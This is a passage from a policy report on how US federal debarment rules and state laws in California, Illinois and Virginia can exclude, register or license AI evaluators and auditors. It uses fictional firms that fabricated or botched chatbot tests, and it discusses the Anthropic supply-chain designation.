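2. The agency may repeat any part of the test or have another laboratory do so. Harbor will supply whatever the second tester needs to reproduce the conditions. If Harbor departed from the agreed method, it will redo the work at its own expense.
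3. Harbor will list every AI developer or vendor that it, its owners or the staff on this job have worked for or invested in during the past three years. It will report any change within five days, until one year after the final report.
4. Harbor will name each AI system it uses on the job and what it uses it for. A named employee will check all AI-written text and citations, and a sample of any scores an AI system assigned. Harbor will not enter claimants' data into an outside AI system, or let a model grade its own answers, without written permission.

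The agency's contract with Calder should require Calder to keep an unchanged copy of the chatbot so that it can be re-tested. To protect companies like Calder, the FAR already requires an evaluator that sees another company's confidential information to sign an agreement with that company to protect the information and use it only for the job. The officer must obtain a copy of the agreement.

The term on AI use fills a gap in the government's own clauses. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, introduced a clause on large language models. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only in internal systems the government isn't buying. It therefore wouldn't cover an evaluator that used a chatbot to draft its findings. The term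 should list the specific uses it permits, because permission for one use is easily extended to others, as happened in Deloitte's Australian welfare review.

### Ending the contract for default

If Harbor breaks these terms, the agency can terminate the contract for default. It normally has to warn Harbor in writing and allow time for a fix, and it can charge Harbor the extra cost of a replacement. If Harbor challenges the decision and wins, the law generally treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the agency has to pay for the work done. An agency can also terminate for convenience from the start, which avoids a fight over fault but leaves no default in FAPIIS for the next officer to see.

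Agencies often discover bad testing only after they have accepted the report and paid for it, when little of the contract is left to terminate. Holding back part of the fee until a re-test is complete would give the agency some leverage. The Australian department recovered only the last instalment of Deloitte's fee.

### When refusals add up to a ban

An officer who has refused Harbor once may want to keep refusing it. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that agencies generally may exclude a firm from contracting only through suspension or debarment, both of which come with procedural protections. Lawyers call an exclusion that bypasses these protections "de facto debarment".

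The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). In 1979 the company was the low bidder for a substantial military contract, but the contracting officer refused it because it "lacked integrity", and another refusal followed on the same ground. The company had no right to any particular contract, but the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process. The court held that this protection applies when charges of dishonesty in effect bar a firm from government work, because the firm loses both its good name and its business. The government must then notify the firm of the charges as soon as possible and give it some chance to answer before acting, but the court didn't require a full trial-style hearing.

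The Commerce Department says grant applicants have the same rights, so the rule would also protect a university laboratory that uses federal grants to test AI.

No fixed number of refusals amounts to a ban. GAO has ruled that repeated findings of non-responsibility can amount to de facto debarment, and that even one can if it is part of a long-term attempt to disqualify the firm. In the same ruling, it found no violation of the bidder's constitutional right to a hearing, because the buying agency had never found that the firm lacked integrity. A firm can also sue over broad exclusion while it still has some government work. A federal court in Washington allowed such a claim in a 2012 case about a naval architecture firm, according to LexPlug's *Phillips v. Mabus Case Brief*.

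Secrecy is a weak reason for denying a firm the chance to respond. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for a maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company, a label that bars a firm from certain contracts. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that national security always justifies acting without notice, and held that the department should have disclosed the unclassified basis for the listing and let the company respond first. An agency that based its doubts about an evaluator partly on classified tests might well have to do the same.

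If an officer refuses Harbor in March for hiding its work for Calder, and colleagues copy the finding in June and September without asking Harbor about it, Harbor would have a strong claim by September. The March officer should have let Harbor respond to the allegation before refusing it the contract, and the later officers should have asked whether Harbor had since corrected its disclosures. Refusing Harbor because it lacks a skill is much safer, since that doesn't question its honesty and Harbor can acquire the skill before the next bid. Officials who believe Harbor should get no federal work should send the file to the debarring official.

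## Suspension and debarment from all federal work

A debarring official can shut an AI evaluator out of new contracts with every agency in the executive branch, and can do so before hearing the firm's side. The procedure is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026). The rewritten text posted as *FAR Overhaul* keeps the substance, and the September 2026 proposal mostly renumbers it, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposal would also add a cause for debarment unrelated to the quality of a firm's work, namely breaking a planned contract clause on discrimination linked to diversity programs.

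### Causes and standards of proof

The official can debar a firm after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud on a public contract, or for offenses such as bribery, falsifying records or making false statements. Without a court ruling, the official can debar a firm for a serious breach of a government contract, such as a willful failure to perform or a history of unsatisfactory work. The official can also debar a firm if its leaders know of credible evidence of fraud on a contract and don't tell the government. This duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment. Any other cause serious enough to affect the firm's present responsibility can also justify debarment.

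Unless a court has already ruled, the official must find that the misconduct more likely than not happened (a "preponderance of the evidence") to debar. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence", enough to support a reasonable belief, but the official must also conclude that the government needs immediate protection. An indictment counts as adequate evidence on its own. Without one, the official weighs how much information there is, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates it.

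| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Adequate evidence, and a need for immediate action | A conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence |
| When the firm loses access to new awards | At once | When the official proposes debarment |
| Time to respond | 30 days from receiving the notice | 30 days from receiving the notice |
| Length | 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks, and longer only if legal proceedings have begun | Generally no more than three years |

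### From referral to decision

Most cases start with a referral, a written request to the debarring official with supporting documents. Contracting officers and law enforcement send many of these, and members of the public with evidence can send them too. Agencies referred 2,018 matters in fiscal year 2023, and officials declined 56, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, a body of agency representatives that reports to Congress. If several agencies deal with the same firm, they use the committee to agree on which one will lead.

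The official may first describe the alleged misconduct in a pre-notice letter and ask the firm to explain. This letter doesn't exclude the firm from federal work, but a formal notice of proposed debarment does, as Maynard Nexsen's *FAR Council Publishes Final Rule to Update Suspension and Debarment Procedures* stresses. The official's choice between the two can therefore decide whether a small evaluator gets its next contract.

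The notice must describe the conduct specifically enough for the firm to answer. A general denial is not enough, so the firm must give facts that contradict the notice. It must also list its affiliates, any other exclusions and any related court cases. If the firm raises a genuine dispute about an important fact, and no court has settled the matter, the agency must let it appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The debarring official can assign another official to find the facts, and can reject those findings only if they are arbitrary or clearly wrong. When there is no factual dispute and no suspension in effect, the decision is due within 45 days after the record closes, though the official can extend this for good cause.

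Once the misconduct is proven, the firm must persuade the official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official considers how far the wrongdoing spread, whether managers tolerated it, and whether the firm reported the problem itself, cooperated, repaid the money and disciplined the people involved, but none of these factors is decisive.

The agency then has three working days to list the ban on SAM.gov, the government's contractor database. Contracting officers must check the list when bids arrive and again just before they make an award. The listing includes an end date, which takes into account any time the firm spent suspended. The official can extend a debarment if the government still needs protection, but not solely on the original facts. The official can also lift it early, for instance because new evidence has emerged, a court has reversed the conviction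 or the firm has genuinely changed its owners or managers. Otherwise the ban expires on its end date. The firm doesn't have to prove that it has improved, though it must still satisfy the contracting officer the next time it bids.

### Grants and other agreements

A university laboratory that tests AI on a federal grant comes under a parallel set of rules, the Nonprocurement Common Rule in 2 CFR Part 180. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register, separate systems developed over time for government purchases and for grants, cooperative agreements and loans. Both use the same standards of proof and generally limit debarment to three years. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) brought them closer together, but a proposed debarment still excludes a firm immediately under the FAR and not under the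 grant rules.

A ban under either system applies to both, so an evaluator debarred for faking tests on a Defense Department contract can't receive a National Science Foundation grant. The grant rules also cover people in technical posts who can substantially influence a project's outcome, so a laboratory couldn't put a debarred researcher in charge of its testing.

Agencies also pay for some research and prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the FAR. The FAR Council declined to extend its debarment rules to these agreements, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule*. An agency that pays an evaluator this way should write its own exclusion term into the agreement.

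### Who the ban covers and what carries on

Debarment covers every division of a firm unless the official limits it, for instance to the testing arm of a large consultancy. It covers affiliates, such as a parent company or another business with the same owner, only if the official names them and gives them notice and a chance to respond. A new company that the same people set up after the debarment also counts as an affiliate.

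The official can hold the firm responsible for an employee's serious misconduct if the employee was doing the firm's work, or if the firm knew of the conduct or approved it. The official can also ban officers and employees who took part in the firm's misconduct or had reason to know about it. In a field with few specialists, banning the person who ordered the fabrication may protect the government better than banning the company.

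Other contractors may not give a banned firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless they have a compelling reason and notify the contracting officer first. Ready-made commercial products are exempt. Suppose the fictional Calder Systems is selling an agency a chatbot and wants to include an outside test in the contract. It normally couldn't pay a debarred Harbor Testing $60,000 for the test, but it could pay $40,000. The threshold leaves a gap because $40,000 can buy a useful AI test.

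Existing contracts can continue unless the agency head orders otherwise, but the agency can't add new work or extend them without explaining its compelling reasons in writing. The agency head can also allow a new award by giving compelling reasons in writing. This exception could matter if only one evaluator had the clearances to test a classified system, although if that firm had been debarred for dishonesty, a second laboratory would need to check all its work.

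Private work carries on, including audits that state laws require, and states and foreign governments keep their own exclusion lists.

### An evaluator that invented its logs

Suppose Harbor has been paid $400,000 to put 2,000 questions to Calder's benefits chatbot, and the case runs through 2027 as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Agency staff find only 300 of Harbor's questions in the chatbot's log. They ask Harbor for the saved answers. |
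| January 19 | Harbor sends 2,000 answers. File data show that it created 1,700 of them on January 15. |
| January 25 | The contracting officer refers the case to the debarring official and alerts the agency's inspector general. |
| February 8 | The official suspends Harbor, which has two other federal bids pending, and emails the notice. |
| February 11 | Deadline for listing Harbor on SAM.gov. |
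| March 10 | Deadline for Harbor's response. It denies wrongdoing but offers no specific facts. |
| March 22 | The official proposes debarment. |
| April 21 | Deadline for Harbor's reply. This time an engineer swears that the agency's log had failed and lost entries. |
| May 18 | Hearing. Calder's administrator shows that the log was complete. A former Harbor tester testifies that a manager ordered the answers made up. |
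| June 14 | The hearing officer issues written findings against Harbor. |
| July 12 | The official debars Harbor and the manager until February 7, 2030, three years after the suspension began. |

Debarment takes six months, but suspension cuts Harbor off from new federal work four weeks after the agency spots the missing questions. The suspension is easy to justify because falsifying records is a listed cause and the file dates corroborate the gap in the log. Harbor also has bids pending, so the government can't wait for debarment.

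For debarment, the listed cause for falsified records requires a conviction or civil judgment, so the official would instead rely on Harbor's willful failure to perform the contract and on the catch-all provision. Harbor's bare denial in March wasn't enough to force a hearing, but the engineer's statement in April was, because it gave a specific fact that the agency had to disprove.

A criminal investigation could slow this process. If prosecutors warned that a hearing would damage their case, the agency could refuse Harbor one during the suspension. The debarment rules have no such exception, so the official might keep Harbor suspended until the criminal case ends instead of proposing debarment. A suspension can't last more than 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun, so the agency can't shut Harbor out indefinitely on adequate evidence alone.

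### An evaluator that was merely incompetent

Another invented firm, Aldgate Labs, did the same job honestly but badly. It asked all 2,000 questions and kept every answer. But it took the questions from a public benchmark that the chatbot had seen in training, and its scoring rules accepted vague replies as correct. It reported an error rate of 4%, but a re-test with new questions found 12%.

The debarring official will struggle to suspend Aldgate. The specific causes for suspension mostly concern dishonesty and violations of particular laws, and they do not include poor work. The official will have to rely on the catch-all cause, and it is hard to argue that the government needs immediate protection from a firm that hands over its records and answers questions.

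Debarment is possible in principle because the listed causes include a history of unsatisfactory performance on "one or more contracts", but the breach must be serious enough to justify debarment, and one bad report hardly amounts to a history. Aldgate would probably point out that the contract didn't forbid public benchmarks, and it could find an expert to call its scoring defensible. The agency would need its own expert, and the hearing would become an argument about test design, which has few settled rules. In Harbor's case, the official only had to compare a log with a report.

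Even if the agency wins that argument, Aldgate can hire a statistician and start checking whether models have seen its questions, so it may well be presently responsible by the time of the decision. A dishonest firm finds it harder to show present responsibility because the official has to trust the people promising to improve.

Even if debarment exists only to protect the government, a firm's motives matter. Claimants get the same wrong answers whether an evaluator is dishonest or incompetent, and an incompetent one that sincerely believes in its method might even do more damage, because it will keep using the method. But dishonesty gives an official reason to doubt all of a firm's work, whereas a flawed method may affect only one kind of test. Better contract terms can also prevent flawed methods more easily than dishonesty.

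The sensible course is to give Aldgate a poor performance review, refuse it similar work until it passes a practical test, and perhaps send a pre-notice letter. A formal proposal to debar would cut it off from every agency before anyone had resolved the technical dispute. Debarment would be much easier to justify if Aldgate failed on three contracts after agencies had told it what was wrong. Officers who agreed among themselves never to hire Aldgate would risk a claim of de facto debarment.

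### Whether reform should be enough

Because debarment isn't a punishment, a firm that has fixed its problems has a good argument for avoiding it. Firms usually avoid it through an administrative agreement, a published settlement in which the firm accepts conditions and the official doesn't exclude it. According to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, typical conditions are better governance, an independent monitor and the removal of people associated with the violation. A firm can also accept a voluntary exclusion, which keeps it out of federal work for an agreed period.

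An administrative agreement can protect the government better than debarment. A debarred evaluator may wait three years and come back unchanged, while one under an agreement has to change now and is monitored as it does. Agreements also preserve competition in a field with few qualified firms. And they give a company that discovers fabrication a reason to report it, because a firm that expects to be debarred whatever it does will be tempted to keep quiet.

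The objection is that officials may be unable to tell whether a firm has really reformed or only written a new ethics manual. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2018 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had insufficiently documented five of the seven agreements it issued between fiscal year 2012 and February 2017. This doesn't show that the firms failed to reform, but poor records make it hard to check. Large firms can also afford monitors and lawyers that small ones can't. According to Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, agencies exclude small US firms far more often than large ones, although this may partly be because there are many more small firms.

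The objection is stronger for auditors, because agencies can rarely check the work themselves. If the worst consequence of inventing results is a monitor and some training, a few firms will take the risk.

An agreement seems reasonable when a few employees faked results, the firm reported them and those employees are gone. Harbor would not deserve one in July 2027, since a manager ordered the fabrication and the firm then sent the agency false records. If new owners of a firm like Harbor later asked for an early end to the ban, the official could insist on conditions for testing as well as ethics. For example, the firm could pay another laboratory to repeat a sample of its tests every quarter and recheck the reports it had already sold to the government. Agencies may still be relying on those reports, and neither a ban nor an ethics program corrects them.

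### How often agencies use these powers

In fiscal year 2023, agencies reported 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments. Homeland Security made 315 of the debarments. Agencies also signed 47 administrative agreements and sent 97 pre-notice letters. These are counts of actions, so a firm that an agency suspended, proposed for debarment and then debarred in one year appears three times. The counts also include actions against individuals.

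The three kinds of exclusion total 2,597. Agencies reported 4,812 in fiscal year 2013, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Report Shows Continued Growth in Suspensions and Debarments* (2014). The number therefore fell by almost half in a decade, though the set of agencies reporting differed slightly.

Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, used SAM.gov data from selected major agencies to count excluded parties, counting each party once. The total fell from 415 in fiscal year 2024 to 258 in fiscal year 2025, the lowest in the study's ten years (summarized in Robbins 2025). They call this level "shockingly low" and suggest staff cuts and better contractor behavior as possible reasons. Officials also increasingly talk to firms before sending a notice, and firms improve their compliance programs to avoid receiving one. The count leaves out Homeland Security, where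 exclusions have risen slightly since 2023.

The decline may mean that early talks are fixing problems that used to end in exclusion, or that officials are missing more of them. Robbins and Nguyen also worry about consistency, because the government has to explain why it settles some cases quietly and excludes other firms at once. Judging by the numbers, a busy debarring office may be slow to take on a case against an AI evaluator that depends on a technical argument about test design.

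### Arthur Andersen

The best-known auditor to lose access to federal contracts is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. On March 14, 2002, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Andersen with obstruction of justice, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The next day the General Services Administration suspended both Andersen and Enron from new federal contracts. It didn't have to wait for a trial, because an indictment is adequate evidence for a suspension.

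A jury convicted Andersen in June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had allowed a guilty verdict without proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then little remained of the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

Arthur Andersen collapsed because it lost its private audit work, not because of the federal suspension. Major clients had begun leaving before the indictment, and SEC rules barred a firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies. The ban on government contracts was a small loss by comparison.

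A suspension of a year or more might put an AI evaluator that depends on federal work out of business, even if a court later cleared it. Officials don't have to suspend a firm just because a cause exists, and they can limit a suspension to one division. When the evidence is a single accusation and the firm has no bids pending, a pre-notice letter would be fairer. Harbor's case is different because of the forged files and the two pending bids.

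### Suing under the False Claims Act

Debarment doesn't recover the government's money, but the government can use the False Claims Act to do so. The Act makes a firm liable for knowingly submitting false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake or ordinary negligence. A liable firm owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,600 per false claim at 2025 rates.

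Suppose Harbor sent four invoices for its $400,000 contract and a court found the report worthless. Tripling the loss gives $1.2 million, and penalties for the invoices would bring the total to about $1.3 million. The former tester who testified against Harbor could have brought the case on the government's behalf. If the government had then joined the case, the tester would normally have received 15% to 25% of the money, or about $195,000 to $325,000. A reward that large might persuade someone to report a fabrication that no re-test would have caught.

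Aldgate would probably owe nothing under the act, since it believed its results were correct. It would be more likely to be liable if it had certified that it followed a contract's test method without checking whether it had.

An agency that learns of a violation should be careful about paying the next invoice. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 case about health care billing, the Supreme Court held that paying in full despite actual knowledge of a violation is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to the government's decision to pay.

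A civil judgment for fraud is cause for debarment, and a settlement that creates liability for the wrongdoing can be too. In either case, the debarring official doesn't have to prove the facts again. Settlement agreements with the Justice Department normally leave agencies free to debar the firm afterwards. Repaying the money still helps the firm, because restitution is one factor in deciding whether it is presently responsible. The False Claims Act does little about audits that AI companies buy to comply with state law, because the government usually hasn't paid for them.

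### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department excluded Anthropic under supply-chain laws, which have their own regulations and are separate from the FAR's debarment rules. On March 4, 2026, the Defense Secretary sent Anthropic notices under two of these laws, one specific to the military and the other the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which applies across the government.

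Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California struck down the one under the military law, finding that the department had exceeded the statute and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting. The California ruling doesn't lift the FASCSA order because the two rulings concern different laws.

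The majority accepted that Anthropic could manipulate the software. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court didn't require malice, writing in a passage quoted in Anthropic's petition for rehearing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports that the majority also treated procedural shortfalls as harmless, reasoning that a proper process would not have changed the Secretary's decision.

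In a debarment, by contrast, the official has to consider the firm's answer and decide whether it can be trusted now. The designation also restricts other companies more. A prime contractor can normally keep using a debarred firm's ready-made software. Under the FASCSA order, defense contractors may have to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products on covered work, or remove them, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

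Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." If that is right, the law could reach evaluators too. Many supply their own testing software, update it remotely and limit how customers may use it. An agency that disliked an evaluator's findings might call the software a supply-chain risk without having to prove the findings wrong. No agency is known to have tried this, and the law covers technology products, so it would be hard to apply to a written report alone.

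On November 18, the government urged the full court to deny Anthropic a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

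## State registration and licensing of AI auditors

A federal debarment doesn't stop an AI developer from paying the debarred auditor with its own money. A state can prevent this by requiring auditors to register or get a license before selling any audits. California has enacted such a rule, which takes effect in 2029, along with a voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise. Illinois has ordered developers to buy audits but doesn't vet the auditors. Virginia drafted a licensing requirement but enacted only a study.

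### What California asks of registered auditors

AB 1405, Chapter 178 of California's 2026 statutes, puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of the state's register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The governor has ordered the register to open by December 2027, so auditors will have about a year to sign up before registration becomes mandatory.

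Under the enacted text in CalMatters, the fictional Harbor Testing would pay an annual fee and file information for the agency to post online. The filing would include its contact details, its certifications, a description of itself in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards Harbor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, though Harbor could black out trade secrets. The agency would then issue a registration number, which Harbor would have to show in all its advertising for covered audits.

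The state agency has no stated ground for rejecting an applicant. Applicants also don't have to disclose past sanctions, so a firm that a federal agency had debarred for fabricating test logs could register without mentioning the debarment, unless the state agency's regulations add the question.

The rules on how registered auditors work are much stricter than the rules on who may register. Harbor would have to follow widely recognized standards where they exist and assign a team with the necessary skills. Its report would have to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that Harbor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence. Harbor would also have to keep the documents supporting its results for at least ten years, longer than most agencies would think to ask for in a contract.

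Harbor couldn't audit a system it had helped design or operate. It also couldn't take an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, which probably rules out auditing Calder Systems while Harbor's consulting arm earns $900,000 a year from Calder. A reasonable fee for the audit itself doesn't count as a conflict. Harbor couldn't assign anyone who had worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

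Lawmakers dropped some protections before enacting the law. The 2025 version, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids seeking or negotiating for the job during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and start job talks days later. The earlier version also restricted the disclosure of clients' confidential information. The enacted law has no such rule, although the agency can add standards of professional conduct.

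### Which audits need a registered auditor

A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and needs to comply with state law. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to regulate its own conduct, such as rules for who must approve a release or how staff record safety incidents.

The definition includes voluntary audits. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If one of them hired Harbor to check its compliance, Harbor would need to register, even though no law required the audit. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required from an independent third party. The Senate committee noted at the time that no such requirement existed, so that version would at first have applied to no audits.

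The definition probably leaves out most of what an evaluator does. Asking a benefits chatbot 2,000 questions and counting the wrong answers measures the chatbot's output, not its owner's internal controls. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason. The drafting history of a companion law, SB 813, supports this reading. A draft collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defined a covered audit as one that checks whether an AI system meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. The final version replaced that with the language about internal controls. Some cases are borderline, such as a test of a safety filter that state law requires, because the filter could count as one of the "systems" in the definition. The agency could settle these cases by regulation.

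An Illinois audit of a California company is probably not covered either. The law doesn't define "state law", but registered auditors have to list the California laws they work under, which suggests that lawmakers meant California law.

California does not generally require private companies to have their AI audited, as the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, pointed out in a letter opposing SB 813. The one clear mandate for private companies is the independent child-safety audit that California will require for companion chatbots. That audit would normally be covered because it checks compliance with a state statute.

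AB 1405 does not affect audits required by another law that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". If the chatbot audits begin before 2029, their auditors could argue that they never have to register. California's register may therefore apply at first mainly to audits that companies choose to buy.

### Complaints and removal

Anybody can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement. Harbor couldn't use employment contracts to stop its staff from reporting violations, or retaliate against those who did. An auditor's staff are often the only people who know that it invented its results. Technet and other industry groups called these protections unnecessary because California already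 protects whistleblowers, but a rule written for auditors' staff is easier for them to find and rely on.

After receiving a report, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it needs, but it doesn't have to. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so an auditor may never attract attention if no client or employee complains, and a client that received an undeserved clean audit report has no reason to complain.

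Any violation is grounds for removal and for referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Auditors first get a chance to "cure or contest" a removal, which works well for a missing registration number or an out-of-date procedure. It works poorly for invented results, because redoing the audit would correct the report without making the firm honest. The agency can set the procedure, and it would be sensible to let firms cure only failings that someone else can check.

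The law sets no fine and no minimum time off the register. Unlike the federal debarment rule, it does not treat a new company set up by the same people as an affiliate of the debarred one. It also names no penalty for selling audits without registering, so prosecutors would probably have to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, which lets them sue a business for breaking another statute.

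Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's rules. If the agency finds that one has violated the law, it notifies the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules and uses a regulator with experience of discipline. But the board may know little about AI, and Deloitte's Australian welfare review contained invented citations despite the profession's standards. The law is also unclear on whether the agency could remove an accountant if the board took no action.

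### California's voluntary status

SB 813, signed the same day as AB 1405, creates the status of independent verification organization (IVO), which the Government Operations Agency will award. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria and application rules.

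The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit evidence of their qualifications, along with the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but the fees may not depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any change in funding that affects its independence.

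The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. Because the field has few settled rules, Aldgate Labs, the invented firm that tested a chatbot with questions the model had seen in training, could answer a complaint under AB 1405 by saying that it had broken no widely recognized standard. As an IVO, it could still lose its designation because its work gave good reason to doubt its competence.

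Losing the designation would hurt Aldgate much less than removal from the register. Aldgate could keep auditing, because no company has to hire an IVO. The provision that makes some audits relevant in court covers audits performed to "a standard identified under this chapter", whether or not an IVO performs them. The Business Software Alliance complained that nobody knows how a standard is identified.

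Earlier versions of the bill offered developers more in return for certification. One had the Attorney General approve private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and made certification a defense against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Such legal protection would have drawn in far more developers, but it would also have given them much more reason to seek out a lenient certifier, and made such a certifier much more dangerous to everyone else.

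### Illinois requires audits but licenses nobody

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and include the lead auditor's signature.

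No official checks an auditor's competence before the audit begins. The developer makes that judgment, and the state has no list of auditors from which it could remove a bad one.

Officials will also have trouble judging the audit afterwards, because the developer need only send the state a redacted report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years after that. But if the state's emergency management agency or the Attorney General asks for access to the report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act includes a records exemption for unredacted copies, which suggests that officials will sometimes hold one, and the Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit.

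The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted material, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. These limits protect valuable secrets and could also leave an auditor with few working papers if somebody later questioned its report. An honest auditor might then be unable to defend itself, and a dishonest one could use the restrictions to excuse its missing records.

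The act penalizes only developers, so a developer that hired an obviously unqualified or conflicted auditor might face a penalty for failing to get the audit the act requires. That gives developers a reason to avoid such auditors, but not to avoid a qualified firm known to be lenient. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, because the Illinois General Assembly gave private parties no right to sue over violations. An auditor that lied in its report could still be sued for fraud or breach of contract, but the most obvious plaintiff is the developer, which may be the party least inclined to sue.

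The act's whistleblower rules bind only developers, so they don't protect an auditor's employee from retaliation by the auditor, though other Illinois law might. The public can report safety incidents to the state, but the act sets up no channel for complaints about auditors. Illinois could fix much of this with a short amendment requiring developers to choose auditors from a register like California's. The emergency management agency must start sending lawmakers annual reports with any recommended changes by January 2029, which will give them an occasion to consider the amendment.

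### Virginia's drafted license

A February 2026 version of Virginia's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), prepared for the House Appropriations Committee, would have created a license for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which runs the state's computer systems, would have issued it.

An applicant for a license had to submit a plan listing the risks it wanted to verify, the level of each it considered acceptable, and how it would measure them. The agency could grant a license only if the applicant was independent of the AI industry and its plan was adequate to keep the risks acceptable. It could also license an applicant for some risks and not others, so a firm might have qualified to verify chatbots' medical advice but not their resistance to hackers.

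The draft didn't require developers to seek verification or bar unlicensed firms from testing AI. The license therefore mostly controlled who could act under the title of IVO, which makes it closer to accreditation than to a medical license.

The draft required the agency to revoke a license on any of five grounds. Three concerned the auditor's conduct: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan and a loss of independence. A fourth applied if technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. That ground makes sense for AI, although a firm that had done nothing wrong might resent being treated like a dishonest one.

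The fifth ground applied if a verified system caused the kind of material harm that verification was meant to prevent. Even a good auditor would eventually trigger this rule. Suppose an IVO does sound work verifying 20 systems, but each still has a 3% chance of causing such harm in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is about 46% in the first year and 84% over three years. Auditors who verified the most systems would be the most likely to lose their licenses. The agency could have let an IVO fix the problem first if the public interest required it, but a better rule would have treated the harm as a reason to investigate the audit.

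The legislature replaced all this with a study. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes the IVO model, reported that the bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and unanimously in the other, and that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed it by mid-April. Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said lawmakers had been kept from acting in 2026 by an order from President Trump that threatened the broadband funds of states that regulated AI.

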